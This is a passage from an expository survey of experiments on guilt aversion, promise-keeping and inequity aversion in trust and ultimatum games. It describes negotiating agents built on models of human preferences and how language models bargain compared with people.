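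The beliefs fit less well with the idea that trust signals high expectations. With the $7 fallback and no messages, the 11 first movers who trusted guessed on average that only 36% of second movers would share. At that rate, trusting earns $3.60 on average, less than the fallback, so they either had another reason to trust or guessed carelessly. Second movers also did not think that first movers expected more when the fallback was better.

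A more serious problem is that the decision to share could shape people's beliefs, rather than the other way around. People who are going to share anyway may assume that most others would too, and that first movers therefore expect it. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect. *Testing Guilt Aversion* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2007) removed this effect by telling people what their partner actually expected. The experimenters paid recipients and first movers for accurate guesses about how much people would give, and showed each guess to the partner who was about to decide. The guessers didn't know that anyone would see their guesses, so they had no reason to inflate them.

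| Game | Decisions | Correlation between the partner's guess and generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, Stockholm | 84 | −0.075 |
| Trust game, Bergen | 88 | 0.085 |
| Charness and Dufwenberg's game without messages, Bergen | 44 | −0.071 |

None of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. Each sample is small enough to miss a modest effect, but if we pool all 216 decisions as though they came from one game, the true correlation is probably between about −0.14 and 0.13. In the third game, people who shared had seen slightly lower guesses (42% on average) than people who kept the money (46%).

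A defender of guilt aversion could reply that people feel bound only by reasonable expectations. *Trust and Guilt Aversion* (Battigalli, 2025) gives a version of the formula that caps the expectation at a legitimate limit, such as an equal share. With an equal-share cap, a recipient who expects 80% of the money causes no more guilt than one who expects half. This would limit the concessions an agent could extract by raising expectations. But the cap doesn't explain the dictator results. When Ellingsen and colleagues left out the six recipients who expected more than half, the correlation was still near zero (−0.008).

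Another possible reply is that people give little weight to a stranger's guess if they did nothing to encourage it. The participants in these three games had made no promises.

### Keeping one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg's data contain a hint that promises also work in some other way. Second movers who promised put the first mover's expectation of sharing at 63% on average, compared with 55% for those who didn't promise. That difference seems too small to explain sharing rates of 79% and 33%. A simple dislike of breaking one's word could explain the gap. Charness and Dufwenberg doubt this, because second movers with similar beliefs were no more likely to share when they could send messages than when only first movers could.

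Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of a promise from that of the expectation it creates. In Jena, 192 students exchanged short messages in pairs before they knew which of the two would divide the money. The divider then had the same choice as Charness and Dufwenberg's second mover, in euros. Before the dividers chose, the computer gave half of them a different recipient. These dividers knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier conversation, but recipients did not know whether a switch had happened. A recipient who had been promised money therefore had the same reason to expect it whether or not there had been a switch, and the divider knew this.

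These are the results for people who had themselves promised to share. The middle column shows how strongly they thought the recipient expected them to share, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| The recipient | Believed expectation | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Had received this person's promise | 0.80 | 73% |
| Had received someone else's promise | 0.76 | 54% |
| Had received no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

If only expectations mattered, the first two rows should have nearly the same rate of sharing and the third a clearly lower one. Instead, people tended to keep their own promises, and other people's promises made almost no difference to whether they shared. Vanberg concludes that people have a preference for keeping promises as such. They may still be avoiding guilt, but the guilt comes from breaking an obligation, whatever the other person expected.

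This account does not easily explain the results with ready-made promises, since someone who sends one has also given their word. Charness and Dufwenberg concluded that those results mainly favoured guilt aversion over a dislike of lying. Expectations may also matter more once a person has made a promise. Later experiments varied how strongly promisers thought the other side expected them to keep their word, and this did change their behaviour.

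On either account, a promise that someone writes to the agent in their own words is good evidence that they will cooperate, although people report less guilt toward AI partners than toward human ones. A promise to somebody else is much weaker evidence. If one agent takes over a negotiation from another, the customer may not feel bound by what they told the first one, unless they see both agents as representing the same company.

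### Changing one thing at a time

All three models of social preferences can explain why a second mover shares in an ordinary trust game. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change only the outcomes, only the intentions or only the expectations. The table gives each model's prediction for the second mover, using Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's version of reciprocity.

| Change | Inequity aversion | Reciprocity | Guilt aversion |
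|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes: all the first mover's payoffs double | Shares less, because sharing now leaves the second mover behind | Shares more, because sharing is now a bigger favour in return | Shares more, because taking everything is now a bigger disappointment |
| Intentions: chance makes the first move | No change | Shares less, because there is no favour to repay | No change |
| Expectations: the first mover was more confident of a share | No change | Shares less, because trusting was less of a favour | Shares more, because taking everything is a bigger disappointment |

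The bottom row suggests another explanation for Ellingsen and colleagues' results. If some people are guilt-averse and others reciprocal, their opposite reactions to expectations could cancel out. Engler, Kerschbamer and Page tested this idea in *Guilt-Averse or Reciprocal?* (2016) and found little evidence for it.

In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) ran the test in the top row with students in Milan. In the control version, stopping gave each player €4, sharing gave each €8, and taking everything gave the second mover €11 and the first mover nothing. The other version doubled the first mover's payoffs, to €8 for stopping and €16 for sharing, and kept the second mover's the same.

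A guilt-averse second mover shares in the control version only if $\theta q$ is at least 3/8, and this threshold falls to 3/16 when the first mover's payoffs double. An inequity-averse second mover needs a $\beta$ of at least 3/11 (0.27) to share in the control version. When the first mover's payoffs double, sharing leaves the second mover €8 behind the first mover, so the threshold for $\beta$ rises to $(3 + 8\alpha)/11$. This is 0.61 if $\alpha$ is 0.47, the mean in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis.

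Sharing fell from 44% to 20%, as inequity aversion predicts. Second movers also thought that first movers put the chance of sharing at 20% instead of 35%. But at those average beliefs, the $\theta$ needed for sharing falls slightly, from about 1.07 to 0.94, so guilt aversion doesn't explain the drop. Stringhi classed only one of the 64 second movers as guilt-averse and nine as inequity-averse.

### Different motives for the same act

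An average can hide people who do respond to expectations. van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019), in *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, looked for them with a trust game in which the first mover sends up to 10 tokens and believes that the experimenter multiplies them by four. The true multiplier is sometimes two or six, and only the second mover knows it. If the first mover sends all 10 tokens and expects half of the proceeds back, the motives lead to these returns:

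| Multiplier | Second mover receives | Inequity-averse return | Guilt-averse return | Opportunist's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Opportunists follow whichever moral rule, inequity aversion or guilt aversion, costs them less money at the time. Of 57 Dutch students, the researchers classed 24 as mainly inequity-averse, 21 as opportunists, 5 as guilt-averse and 7 as greedy. With a multiplier of four, the first three groups returned about the same amounts, so the researchers could not have distinguished them using an ordinary trust game.

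Brain scans gave some support to the idea that these groups reasoned differently. Their activity patterns differed even when the multiplier was four and they behaved the same way. In 19 of the 21 opportunists, the pattern was closer to that of inequity-averse people when the multiplier was two and to that of guilt-averse people when it was six. However, the guilt-averse pattern came from only five people.

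van Baar, Klaassen and colleagues (2020), in *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population*, compared these results with two new samples from the same student population. In one, they reversed the setup, so that the true multiplier was always four and the first mover's belief about it varied. This drew attention to expectations, and guilt aversion did become somewhat more common, but inequity aversion and opportunism remained the leading motives. Participants' own accounts of how they had decided broadly matched the researchers' labels. The mix may well differ in other populations.

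Suppose an agent knows the multiplier is six and sends 10 tokens to someone who thinks the agent believes it is four. The 2020 paper puts the earlier mix at roughly 40% inequity-averse, 40% opportunist, 10% guilt-averse and 10% greedy. If the greedy return nothing, the agent gets back 22 tokens on average. If the agent tells the person beforehand that it knows the multiplier is six, guilt aversion and inequity aversion both imply returning 30, and the average rises to 27. If the multiplier were two, telling the person would lower the average by about one token.

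## Experiments in which agents with each model negotiated with people

*Learning Social Preferences in Games* (Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2004) describes a small, early test of agents that bargained with people. It compared an agent that learned from data what responders care about besides their own points with one that assumed responders care only about their own points.

### The trading game

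Participants played Colored Trails, a game that Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus designed. Two players move on a 4×4 board of coloured squares. Each has four coloured chips and must give up a chip of a square's colour to move onto it. A player scores 100 points for reaching a goal square and 5 for each unused chip, and loses 10 for each square they fall short of the goal. Players often lack a colour they need, so they have a reason to trade.

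One player proposes an exchange of chips, and the other accepts or refuses but can't make a counteroffer. This resembles an ultimatum game, except that both players still score whatever their own chips can earn after a refusal, and a good trade can increase their combined score.

The model represents each offer with four features, from the responder's point of view. Let $\pi_R$ and $\pi_P$ be the responder's and proposer's scores if the responder accepts, and $d_R$ and $d_P$ their scores if the responder refuses.

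- Own gain: $\pi_R - d_R$
- Joint gain: $(\pi_R + \pi_P) - (d_R + d_P)$
- Advantage in outcome: $\pi_R - \pi_P$
- Advantage in trade: $(\pi_R - d_R) - (\pi_P - d_P)$

The two kinds of advantage differ when the players start from unequal positions. A responder who is well ahead before the trade may stay ahead even if the proposer takes nearly all the gains.

The responder's utility $u$ is a weighted sum of the features, and the probability of acceptance is $1/(1+e^{-u})$, which is the quantal response formula for two options with $\lambda = 1$. Gal and colleagues estimated the weights from 192 games among 32 people. They settled on two types of responder because a third type had almost no members.

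| Share of responders | Own gain | Joint gain | Advantage in outcome | Advantage in trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 3.00 | 5.13 | 4.61 | 0.46 |
| 63% | 3.13 | 4.95 | 0.47 | 3.30 |

Both types like a large joint gain, but they also like to gain more than the proposer. These preferences differ from inequity aversion in Fehr and Schmidt's sense because nothing in the model makes people dislike being ahead. The weights are also a poor guide to motives, because own gain is exactly half the sum of joint gain and advantage in trade, so quite different weights can produce nearly the same predictions.

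The agent chooses among all possible exchanges by the rule from the first section, averaged over the two types. Its objective is entirely selfish, and social preferences appear only in its model of its counterpart.

### Four proposers on the same boards

Ten new people took part in the evaluation. The social-preference agent, an equilibrium agent, a Nash-bargaining agent and a human proposer each made an offer on the same 21 boards. The equilibrium agent chose the best exchange for itself among those that left the responder no worse off. The Nash-bargaining agent chose the exchange that maximised the product of the two players' gains, a standard formula for a reasonable compromise.

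| Proposer | Total points | Accepted | Refused | No offer made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-preference agent | 2880 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Human proposers | 2440 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Nash-bargaining agent | 2400 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Equilibrium agent | 2100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

The social-preference agent earned 37% more than the equilibrium agent (significant at the 5% level) and 18% more than the human proposers (significant only at the 10% level). Human proposers were almost never refused, but they passed up four chances to trade.

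One board shows what went wrong for the equilibrium agent.

| Offer from | Proposer's score | Responder's score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No deal) | 75 | 150 | |
| Equilibrium agent | 180 | 155 | Refused |
| Social-preference agent | 170 | 170 | Accepted |
| Human proposer | 170 | 170 | Accepted |
| Nash-bargaining agent | 150 | 190 | Accepted |

The equilibrium agent tried to gain 105 points instead of 95. If people always accept 170 each, asking for 180 pays only if they accept that offer more than 90% of the time. A responder who wants only points would always accept it, because 155 is more than 150. The actual responder gave up 5 points and cost the agent 105. (Reporting the experiment again, Gal, Grosz and colleagues (2010), in *Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks*, give the refused offer as 180 and 160.)

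Gal and colleagues thought this result showed a concern for equal outcomes. But the refusal left the players 75 points apart, while accepting would have left them 25 apart. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, someone with the average $\beta$ of 0.33 would refuse only if their $\alpha$ were above about 1.2, and the average $\alpha$ is 0.47. The uneven split of the gains, 105 to 5, seems a likelier reason for the refusal.

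On another board, the responder would have had 170 points without a deal and the proposer, a social-preference agent, 45. The agent asked for a trade that would leave the responder with 150 and itself with 70. The responder agreed, giving up 20 points so that the agent could gain 25. The agent asked for such favours four times, always from someone much better off, and got them every time, although the 192 training games contained only one example. An equilibrium agent never asks for a favour, because it assumes that nobody would grant one.

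The evaluation used only ten people, and the same ten answered all the offers. The researchers led them to believe that they were playing with a person in every round, because they expected people to behave differently if they knew computers were involved. The experiment therefore shows that modelling social preferences helps an agent when people think they are dealing with a human. An agent that discloses what it is may get different responses, as a later section discusses.

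The way the game is presented also affects people's offers. In another experiment, Gal and colleagues had 16 people play the trading game on a board and gave another 16 the same choices as a table of payoffs. Proposers who saw the table made the equilibrium offer 57 times, compared with 13 times for those who used the board. Proposers using the board offered responders an average gain of 48 points, compared with 36 for those using the table. So people may be more generous, and further from equilibrium, when they trade things they need for a task than when they choose from a table of payoffs. An agent that learned from one format could mispredict people in the other.

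### What proposers believe about responders

The agents so far only had to predict whether a person would accept an offer. An agent that receives offers has a harder problem because, as in the ultimatum game, a generous offer can reflect either what the proposer wants or what they expect the responder to accept. Gal and colleagues had found that people often offered more than they needed to.

*Simultaneously Modeling Humans’ Preferences and their Beliefs about Others’ Preferences* (Ficici and Pfeffer, 2008) presents a model that separates these explanations. It gives each type of proposer one set of weights for their own preferences and another for the preferences they attribute to responders. The model uses only two features, one's own gain and the other player's gain. Ficici and Pfeffer proved that within a type, no two sets of weights produce the same behaviour on every possible offer.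 The data came from 69 people who made 536 proposals in a version of the trading game where the responder might also have a rival offer.

They tested several versions of the model, each with a different assumption about proposers' beliefs, on offers that had not been used for fitting. The last column shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each version gave to the offer a person actually made, out of dozens or hundreds of possible offers.

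| Assumption | Typical probability |
|---|---|
| Beliefs may be wrong and may differ between types of proposer | 1.71% |
| All proposers hold the same beliefs | 1.69% |
| Beliefs match how responders really behave | 1.68% |
| Proposers don't think about the responder at all | 1.20% |
| Proposers think responders want what they want | 1.11% |
| Random choice | 0.67% |

People clearly didn't assume that others were like themselves, since a model with that assumption predicted worse than one that left beliefs out altogether. The evidence that their beliefs were wrong is much weaker (p = 0.07). In a representative fit, about a third of responders were a hard-to-please type, but three-quarters of proposers acted as though half of them were. That would explain some unnecessary generosity. Ficici and Pfeffer add that proposers may have offered more to avoid the risk of a refusal, a motive their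 model didn't include.

In a companion paper, *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information* (2008), they used similar models to build agents for a game with two competing proposers, and tested the agents on 59 new people. Some agents made whatever offer the model considered most likely from a human. Others used the model to find the offer that would earn them the most on average. The table gives the best agent of each kind over 45 boards. (The counts are fractions because the researchers averaged the responses when several proposers made the same offer.)

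| Proposer | Offers accepted | Proposer's total gain | Responders' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that imitated people | 25.9 | 1739 | 1870 |
| Human proposers | 24.9 | 1693 | 1851 |
| Agent that maximised its own gain | 15.2 | 1575 | 572 |

The selfish agent earned about 103 points from each accepted offer, compared with 67 for the agent that put some weight on the responder's gain, but responders accepted so many fewer of the selfish agent's offers that it earned less overall. The two agents used the same models of the responder and the rival, and differed only in their objective.

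Ficici and Pfeffer concluded that their model of responders had not generalised well to the new participants and had led the selfish agent to expect, wrongly, that people would accept aggressive offers. Any agent that optimises against a learned model runs this risk, because it searches for the offer that looks most profitable, and an offer may look profitable because the model overestimates the chance that people will accept it. An imitator stays close to offers that people have made, so the same errors hurt it less. Ficici and Pfeffer deliberately picked boards on which the agents disagreed, so the gaps between the agents would probably be smaller in ordinary play. Still, the result qualifies the 2004 finding that a selfish agent with a learned model earned more than human proposers.

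### A market in which the equilibrium agent won

The best evidence for equilibrium agents comes from a larger experiment, reported in *Human–computer negotiation in a three player market setting* (2017). Haim, Gal and colleagues recruited 500 students in Israel, the United States and China to play a game with one customer and two service providers, modelled on markets such as phone contracts.

The customer starts with 24 chips and each provider with 40. Each chip is worth 5 points. If the customer reaches a provider's goal square, that provider and the customer each get 150 points. Rounds alternate between both providers making offers to the customer and the customer making an offer to one provider of their choice. The customer starts with enough chips to reach either goal and can finish with 225 points without trading.

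In equilibrium, the customer does much better than that by committing to one provider. The customer trades away 11 chips needed to reach the rival provider, receives 40 chips in return, and finishes with 370 points, a gain of 145 from the deal. The chosen provider finishes with 205 points, only 5 more than a provider the customer passes over.

This is about as lopsided as an offer of 3 points out of 100, but people often accepted it. The equilibrium agent outscored human customers by a wide margin in every country.

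| Country | Equilibrium agent as customer | People as customers | People who reached a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 403 | 294 | 315 |
| United States | 383 | 279 | 288 |
| China | 365 | 231 | 294 |

Part of the margin came from people's mistakes. In games among humans, only 60% of customers in China reached a goal, compared with 83% in Israel and 93% in the United States. Some traded away chips they needed, and others got so involved in negotiating that they forgot to move and ran out of time. With the people who failed to reach a goal excluded (last column), the agent still did better by at least 70 points. Its demands were also much tougher than those of human customers.

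As a provider, the equilibrium agent did not score significantly better than people. It offered 40 chips for 11, which leaves a provider with 55 points, plus a 150-point bonus if the customer reaches the goal. This deal beats keeping 200 points only if the customer succeeds at least 97% of the time. At the success rates above, it is worth an average of about 195 points in the United States, 180 in Israel and 145 in China. The agent was right to compete hard for the customer. Its mistake was to assume that the customer would play the rest of the game correctly, which has nothing to do with fairness.

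Haim and colleagues therefore gave a second provider agent each country's success rate and made it risk-averse. It offered 33 chips in the United States, 26 in Israel and 19 in China. By the same arithmetic, these deals are worth about 230, 250 and 250 points. The agent scored significantly more than people in Israel (240 against 200) and China (255 against 220), but the researchers found no significant improvement in the United States, where customers had made the fewest mistakes. Kraus, a co-author, had written in her earlier review that the agent beat people in all three countries.

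A third agent also learned from human games how much a customer had to gain before accepting. It offered 21 chips in Israel instead of 26, and customers accepted just as often. Its average score rose from 240 to 265 over 16 games. So even in this market, an equilibrium agent earned more once it had some data on what people would accept.

### Other agents that used equilibrium strategies

Kraus and her colleagues had tried several equilibrium agents before this one, and most had failed. In a simulated fishing dispute between Canada and Spain, the equilibrium agreement stayed the same, so the agent never compromised. The people who negotiated with it became frustrated, and talks often ended without a deal. The researchers then let the agent start with a more ambitious demand, accept somewhat less than its equilibrium share and guess when the other side was about to walk out. With these changes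 it scored higher than people in both roles, though the difference was significant in only one.

The most direct comparison in Kraus's review used "revelation games", in which two players decide whether to reveal their goals and then bargain for two rounds. People outscored the equilibrium agents, and an agent that had learned how people respond to offers outscored both. The equilibrium agents made very selfish offers in the last round, and people refused most of them. People usually accepted their first-round offers, but these were so generous that the agents gained little. The researchers had hoped the equilibrium agents would do well because previous research suggested that people's decisions about revealing information often follow equilibrium.

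Equilibrium agents also did badly in a trading game where players could break their agreements. The equilibrium strategy is to break every agreement, and an agent that followed it usually failed to reach its goal. A learning agent that predicted how reliably people would keep their agreements outscored people in Lebanon, Israel and the United States.

Game theory has succeeded in some games without bargaining, such as "security games", in which a defender randomises patrols so that an attacker cannot predict them. In a field experiment on fare evasion in Los Angeles, patrol schedules based on game theory worked better than random schedules that officers had adjusted using their knowledge of the current situation. In laboratory experiments, defenders did better still when they allowed for the attacker's limited rationality.

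In "persuasion games", an agent chooses which true information to give a person who then makes a decision. An agent with a learned model of noisy choice earned significantly more than an equilibrium agent when people were choosing a road, but it had no significant advantage when they were running a sandwich business. Kraus suggests that people find it easier to maximise money than a score based on travel time. If so, a model that assumes people maximise money should work better where they are already thinking about profit.

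### Why the results differ

Competition is the most convincing explanation for the success in the contract market. The equilibrium offer on the trading board and the typical offer to a provider in the contract market both gave the recipient 5 points. On the trading board, the responder could give up those 5 points to deprive the proposer of 105. But a provider who refuses may not hurt the customer at all, because the customer can make the same deal with the rival provider. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, even people who hate inequality will accept a bad deal if refusing it can't make the outcome fairer.

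Repetition probably helped as well. Refusing the offer on the trading board ended the game, whereas the customer agent could ask again. Its games lasted about 10 rounds on average, twice as long as games among people, and 69% of them ended with a commitment. The customer makes an offer every other round, so it would make about five in a game of that length. If providers had only a 20% chance of accepting each offer, they would accept at least one of the five in 67% of games. An agent can therefore profit from offers that people usually refuse, as long as it loses little when they refuse. This tactic was more limited in the fishing dispute, where people could end the talks.

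Complexity can help or hurt an equilibrium agent. The contract market was complicated enough that people played badly, which made them easier to outscore, but customers' mistakes also hurt the equilibrium provider. Kraus suggests that equilibrium agents do well in security and persuasion games because the person makes only one choice. That can't be the whole explanation, because an ultimatum responder also makes only one choice and often refuses the equilibrium offer. Unlike that responder, an attacker in a security game has no deal to refuse, and so no way to punish the defender at little loss to themselves.

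The studies also measured success differently. Gal and colleagues compared agents that used rival counterpart models on the same boards. Haim and colleagues compared their customer agent only with people, so their result doesn't show that an agent with a good model of fairness would have earned less. Such an agent should also predict that competing providers will accept low offers, so it might have made similar demands.

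Participants in the contract market received a flat $12 whatever they scored, and knew that they might be playing with a computer. They lost no money by refusing an unfair offer, so it is more striking that so many accepted. But people may also care less about an unfair division of points if nobody will be paid for them. Haim and colleagues defend the flat payment by citing earlier work in which it made little difference to how people played these games.

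Equilibrium agents have a practical advantage because they need no data. The contract market has far too many situations for researchers to observe people in each one. Kraus also reports that adapting a negotiating agent trained in Israel and Egypt to another setting took a lot of time and effort. A designer with few observations might therefore follow Haim and colleagues, who started from the equilibrium and corrected the predictions that hurt the agent's results most.

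### Bargaining with language models

More recent studies have compared how language models and people bargain, but they do not test which model of people earns an agent more. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), buyers and sellers bargained over a price when any deal between $225,000 and $235,000 was better for both than no deal. When the two sides could exchange only numbers, the language-model buyers all opened at $225,000. Human buyers typically opened at about $229,800 and settled at $230,000. A seller's agent that expected every buyer to open at $225,000 would have predicted the language models' offers correctly but underestimated the typical human offer. The models included small ones such as GPT-4.1-nano, so current models may open differently.

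People may also change how they bargain as they get used to such agents. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* suggests that people who realise they are negotiating with a language model that readily concedes may start to demand more, while repeated dealings with agents that extract all they can may weaken norms of fairness. In either case, agents that use a model trained on how people bargain today would help make that model less accurate.

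## Predicting people from data: learned models and language models

An agent can also predict people's choices without first deciding what they want. It needs records of what people did in similar situations and a model that reproduces those choices. Gal and colleagues' trading agent took this approach only in part, because it learned from data how much weight to give each motive, but the researchers chose in advance which motives to include. Other agents rely on data instead of a preset list of motives.

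### Training with copies and training with people

Programs for chess and Go became stronger than any human through self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves, without human data. An agent trained this way in effect models the other player as a copy of itself. That assumption is fairly safe in a two-player constant-sum game, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average result against anyone, and an opponent's mistakes can only improve it. But when two players share a goal, a partner who does something unexpected can ruin the result for both.

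*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) demonstrated this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn joint points for each soup they deliver. Agents trained by self-play scored very well with each other and much worse with people, because their habits worked only if the partner had the same ones. For example, if two copies always walk clockwise around a counter, neither learns what to do when someone comes the other way. The researchers then trained a model to imitate recorded human play, and an agent to score as highly as possible alongside that model. This agent did better with real people than the self-play agents did, although the imitation was far from perfect.

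### Planning with a penalty for straying from human play

A model trained to imitate people copies their mistakes along with their habits. Researchers at Meta looked for a compromise between imitation and self-play in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form alliances that nobody can enforce. Self-play had produced an excellent agent for a two-player version, but in the full game such agents settled on conventions that human players don't share.

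The compromise starts from a policy $\tau$ that imitates people, where $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a person would choose action $a$. The agent then looks for its own policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The first sum is the agent's expected value. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the agent's policy differs from human play, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on this difference. The optimal policy chooses each action $a$ with probability proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}$. If $\tau$ is uniform, this is the quantal response formula, except that a larger $\lambda$ here makes the policy less sensitive to payoffs instead of more.

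Suppose an ultimatum proposer earns the average amounts given in the first section, and people make the four offers below with the invented frequencies in the third column.

| Offer | Agent's average earnings | How often people offer it | $\lambda = 50$ | $\lambda = 5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | 55% | 54% | 37% | 1% |
| 40 | 54 | 30% | 33% | 56% | 99% |
| 30 | 49 | 10% | 10% | 7% | 0% |
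| 20 | 36 | 5% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty also protects the agent from errors in its predictions. Suppose the agent wrongly predicts that an offer of 10 would earn 70 points on average, and people make that offer once in a thousand games. Without the penalty, it would always offer 10. With $\lambda = 5$ it would do so about 4% of the time, but with $\lambda = 1$ the penalty is too weak and it would offer 10 almost every time. Such a penalty might have helped Ficici and Pfeffer's selfish agent, which made aggressive offers because its model was too optimistic.

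The formula can also model an agent's counterparts, since people too deviate from habit when they have enough to gain. The Diplomacy agent that Bakhtin and co-authors described in 2022 planned with a small $\lambda$ for itself and allowed for larger values in other players. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players, two versions of it averaged higher scores than every person who played more than two games. Its successor Cicero, which added written negotiation, finished in the top tenth of participants who played more than once.

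### How accurately learned models predict choices

In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 two-player games where each player had two options. They scored each theory's "completeness" from 0%, as accurate as random guessing, to 100%, as accurate as a neural network trained on the same kind of data.

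| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| One step of reasoning, noisy choices and risk aversion | 82% |
| A similar model in which neural networks set the noise and the depth of reasoning for each game | 97% |

The gain from 82% to 97% came mostly from letting the noise vary. People choose less reliably in games that are hard to think through, and inequality between the players' payoffs was one feature associated with noisier choices. But every theory in the comparison included only a player's own payoff. If some participants gave up points to avoid an unequal result, that would appear as noise in these models, so their success is not evidence against social preferences.

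A learned model can also keep its reasoning steps visible without losing accuracy. *ElementaryNet* (2025) compared GameNet, the leading neural network for simultaneous games played once, with a network that provably cannot reason about an opponent. The restricted network was far less accurate on its own, but the two were equally accurate once the researchers added simulated players who best-respond to each network's predictions.

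The most direct comparison between social-preference models and machine learning uses choices about how to divide money. Fehr and co-authors sorted people into three types, including an altruistic and a predominantly selfish one. The same types appeared independently in four data sets and were stable over time. A model based on the three types predicted new choices as well as one with separate parameters for each person, and substantially better than a state-of-the-art machine learning algorithm.

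In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) told the language model GPT-4.1 to play games with motives described in a profile, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5". For each person, they found the profile that best matched the person's choices in at least four games, and used it to predict the person's choice in another game. The average error was 1.11 times that of a machine learning model trained on other people's choices in the game being predicted. Guessing the choice of a randomly drawn person gave an error 1.43 times that of the trained model. The profiles therefore achieved about three-quarters of the trained model's improvement over such guessing, without any human data from the new game.

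That figure is somewhat too favorable, because it uses whichever number of traits worked best for each game. For 448 of the 1,734 participants, no profile came within 10% of their choices on average. Most of the data came from classrooms, where participants often weren't paid. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that a good match doesn't reveal a motive. For example, fairness was the best single trait for ultimatum responders, but the best set of three traits across all the games was risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust.

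GPT-4.1 had probably encountered descriptions of these classic games in training. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, reduced this problem by generating 883,320 games, nearly all of them new, and having 4,500 people play a random sample of 1,500. Their simulated players were copies of GPT-4o, each told to reason to a certain depth. They fitted the mix of depths to the choices of fewer than 200 people in one older game. The simulated players gave people's choices 1.38 times the probability that Nash equilibrium did, 1.48 times the probability that a cognitive hierarchy model (a relative of level-k reasoning) did, and 1.54 times the probability that GPT-4o without instructions did. The comparison was about depth of reasoning, so it doesn't show how well a similar method would predict fairness in new games.

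### What language models offer and accept

Language models learn from text that includes a lot about how people bargain, so a developer can use one as a negotiating agent without collecting any data. The agent's offers then depend partly on a model of the other party that nobody wrote down.

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) had six models play the ultimatum game for $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either acted for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI. No money changed hands. The third column shows how many percentage points the offer changed when the responder was a person rather than an AI, with the stakes and the proposer's identity held constant.

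| Model | Average offer | Change for a human responder | Lowest share it would accept, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | +7 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23% | −24 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 33% | +27 | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44% | −2 (not significant) | 10% |
| Mistral (7B) | 62% | +7 | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 68% | +13 | 36% |

Four of the six models offered more to people than to machines, which makes sense if people are more likely to refuse. Gemma did the opposite. Four models offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, as people do, while GPT-5 mini hardly changed and Gemma offered more. Offers also differed widely between roles, which the averages don't show. The larger Llama offered about 72 percentage points less when advising a person than when acting for itself.

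Many of the models' written explanations treated refusal as the main danger. In one, Mistral recommended keeping $1 and giving another AI $9 to be sure of a deal. GPT-5 mini more often reasoned that a rational responder accepts any offer. These explanations may not describe how the models chose their offers, but they match the two kinds of error in those offers.

To estimate the lost payoff, Araujo and Uhlig assumed that a human responder accepts 25% or more and refuses anything less. On that assumption, GPT-5 mini acting for itself lost about 60% of the payoff it could have earned with a person, compared with about 8% with another AI. Most models lost a large share in most conditions. But the assumption makes sensible offers look wasteful. Someone who offers 40% keeps 60 points instead of 75, which counts as a 20% loss, although 40% is close to the most profitable offer to real people.

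As with people, comparing the ultimatum game with the dictator game helps separate generosity from fear of refusal. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, ran both games with ten models, at stakes from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees. Only five models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, so the generosity of the others doesn't seem to come from fear of refusal. One of the five, DeepSeek-R1, gave almost nothing as a dictator. Its most common ultimatum offer was a single rupee, though it often offered more.

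Four models always offered more than villagers in northeast India who had played the ultimatum game for the same sums (except the largest), two always offered less, and four offered more at some stakes and less at others. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the models' generosity, because the original instructions were worded to encourage low offers. When Polachek and colleagues asked the models to decide as a human would, most raised their offers, including several that already offered more than the villagers. An agent that asks a language model what a typical person would do could therefore get too generous an answer.

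Other comparisons agree more about how models behave as dictators than as responders. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave away more than human dictators, while all the models it tested except DeepSeek would accept lower offers than human responders. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) estimated Fehr and Schmidt's parameters from models' choices in dictator-style games. Most models favoured equal splits, and their inequity aversion was stronger than people's usually is, though changing the prompt, for example to hide the social context, could shift it. Designers shouldn't use a language model's own acceptances to predict human refusals, because a model that splits equally as a dictator may still accept offers that most people would refuse.

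Teo (2026) argues in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that language models reproduce the textbook solution of a familiar game and lack the limits on thinking that make people depart from it. GPT-5 mini fits this description well. The models that offered 62% or 68% of the money don't, because no textbook solution has a selfish proposer offering that much.

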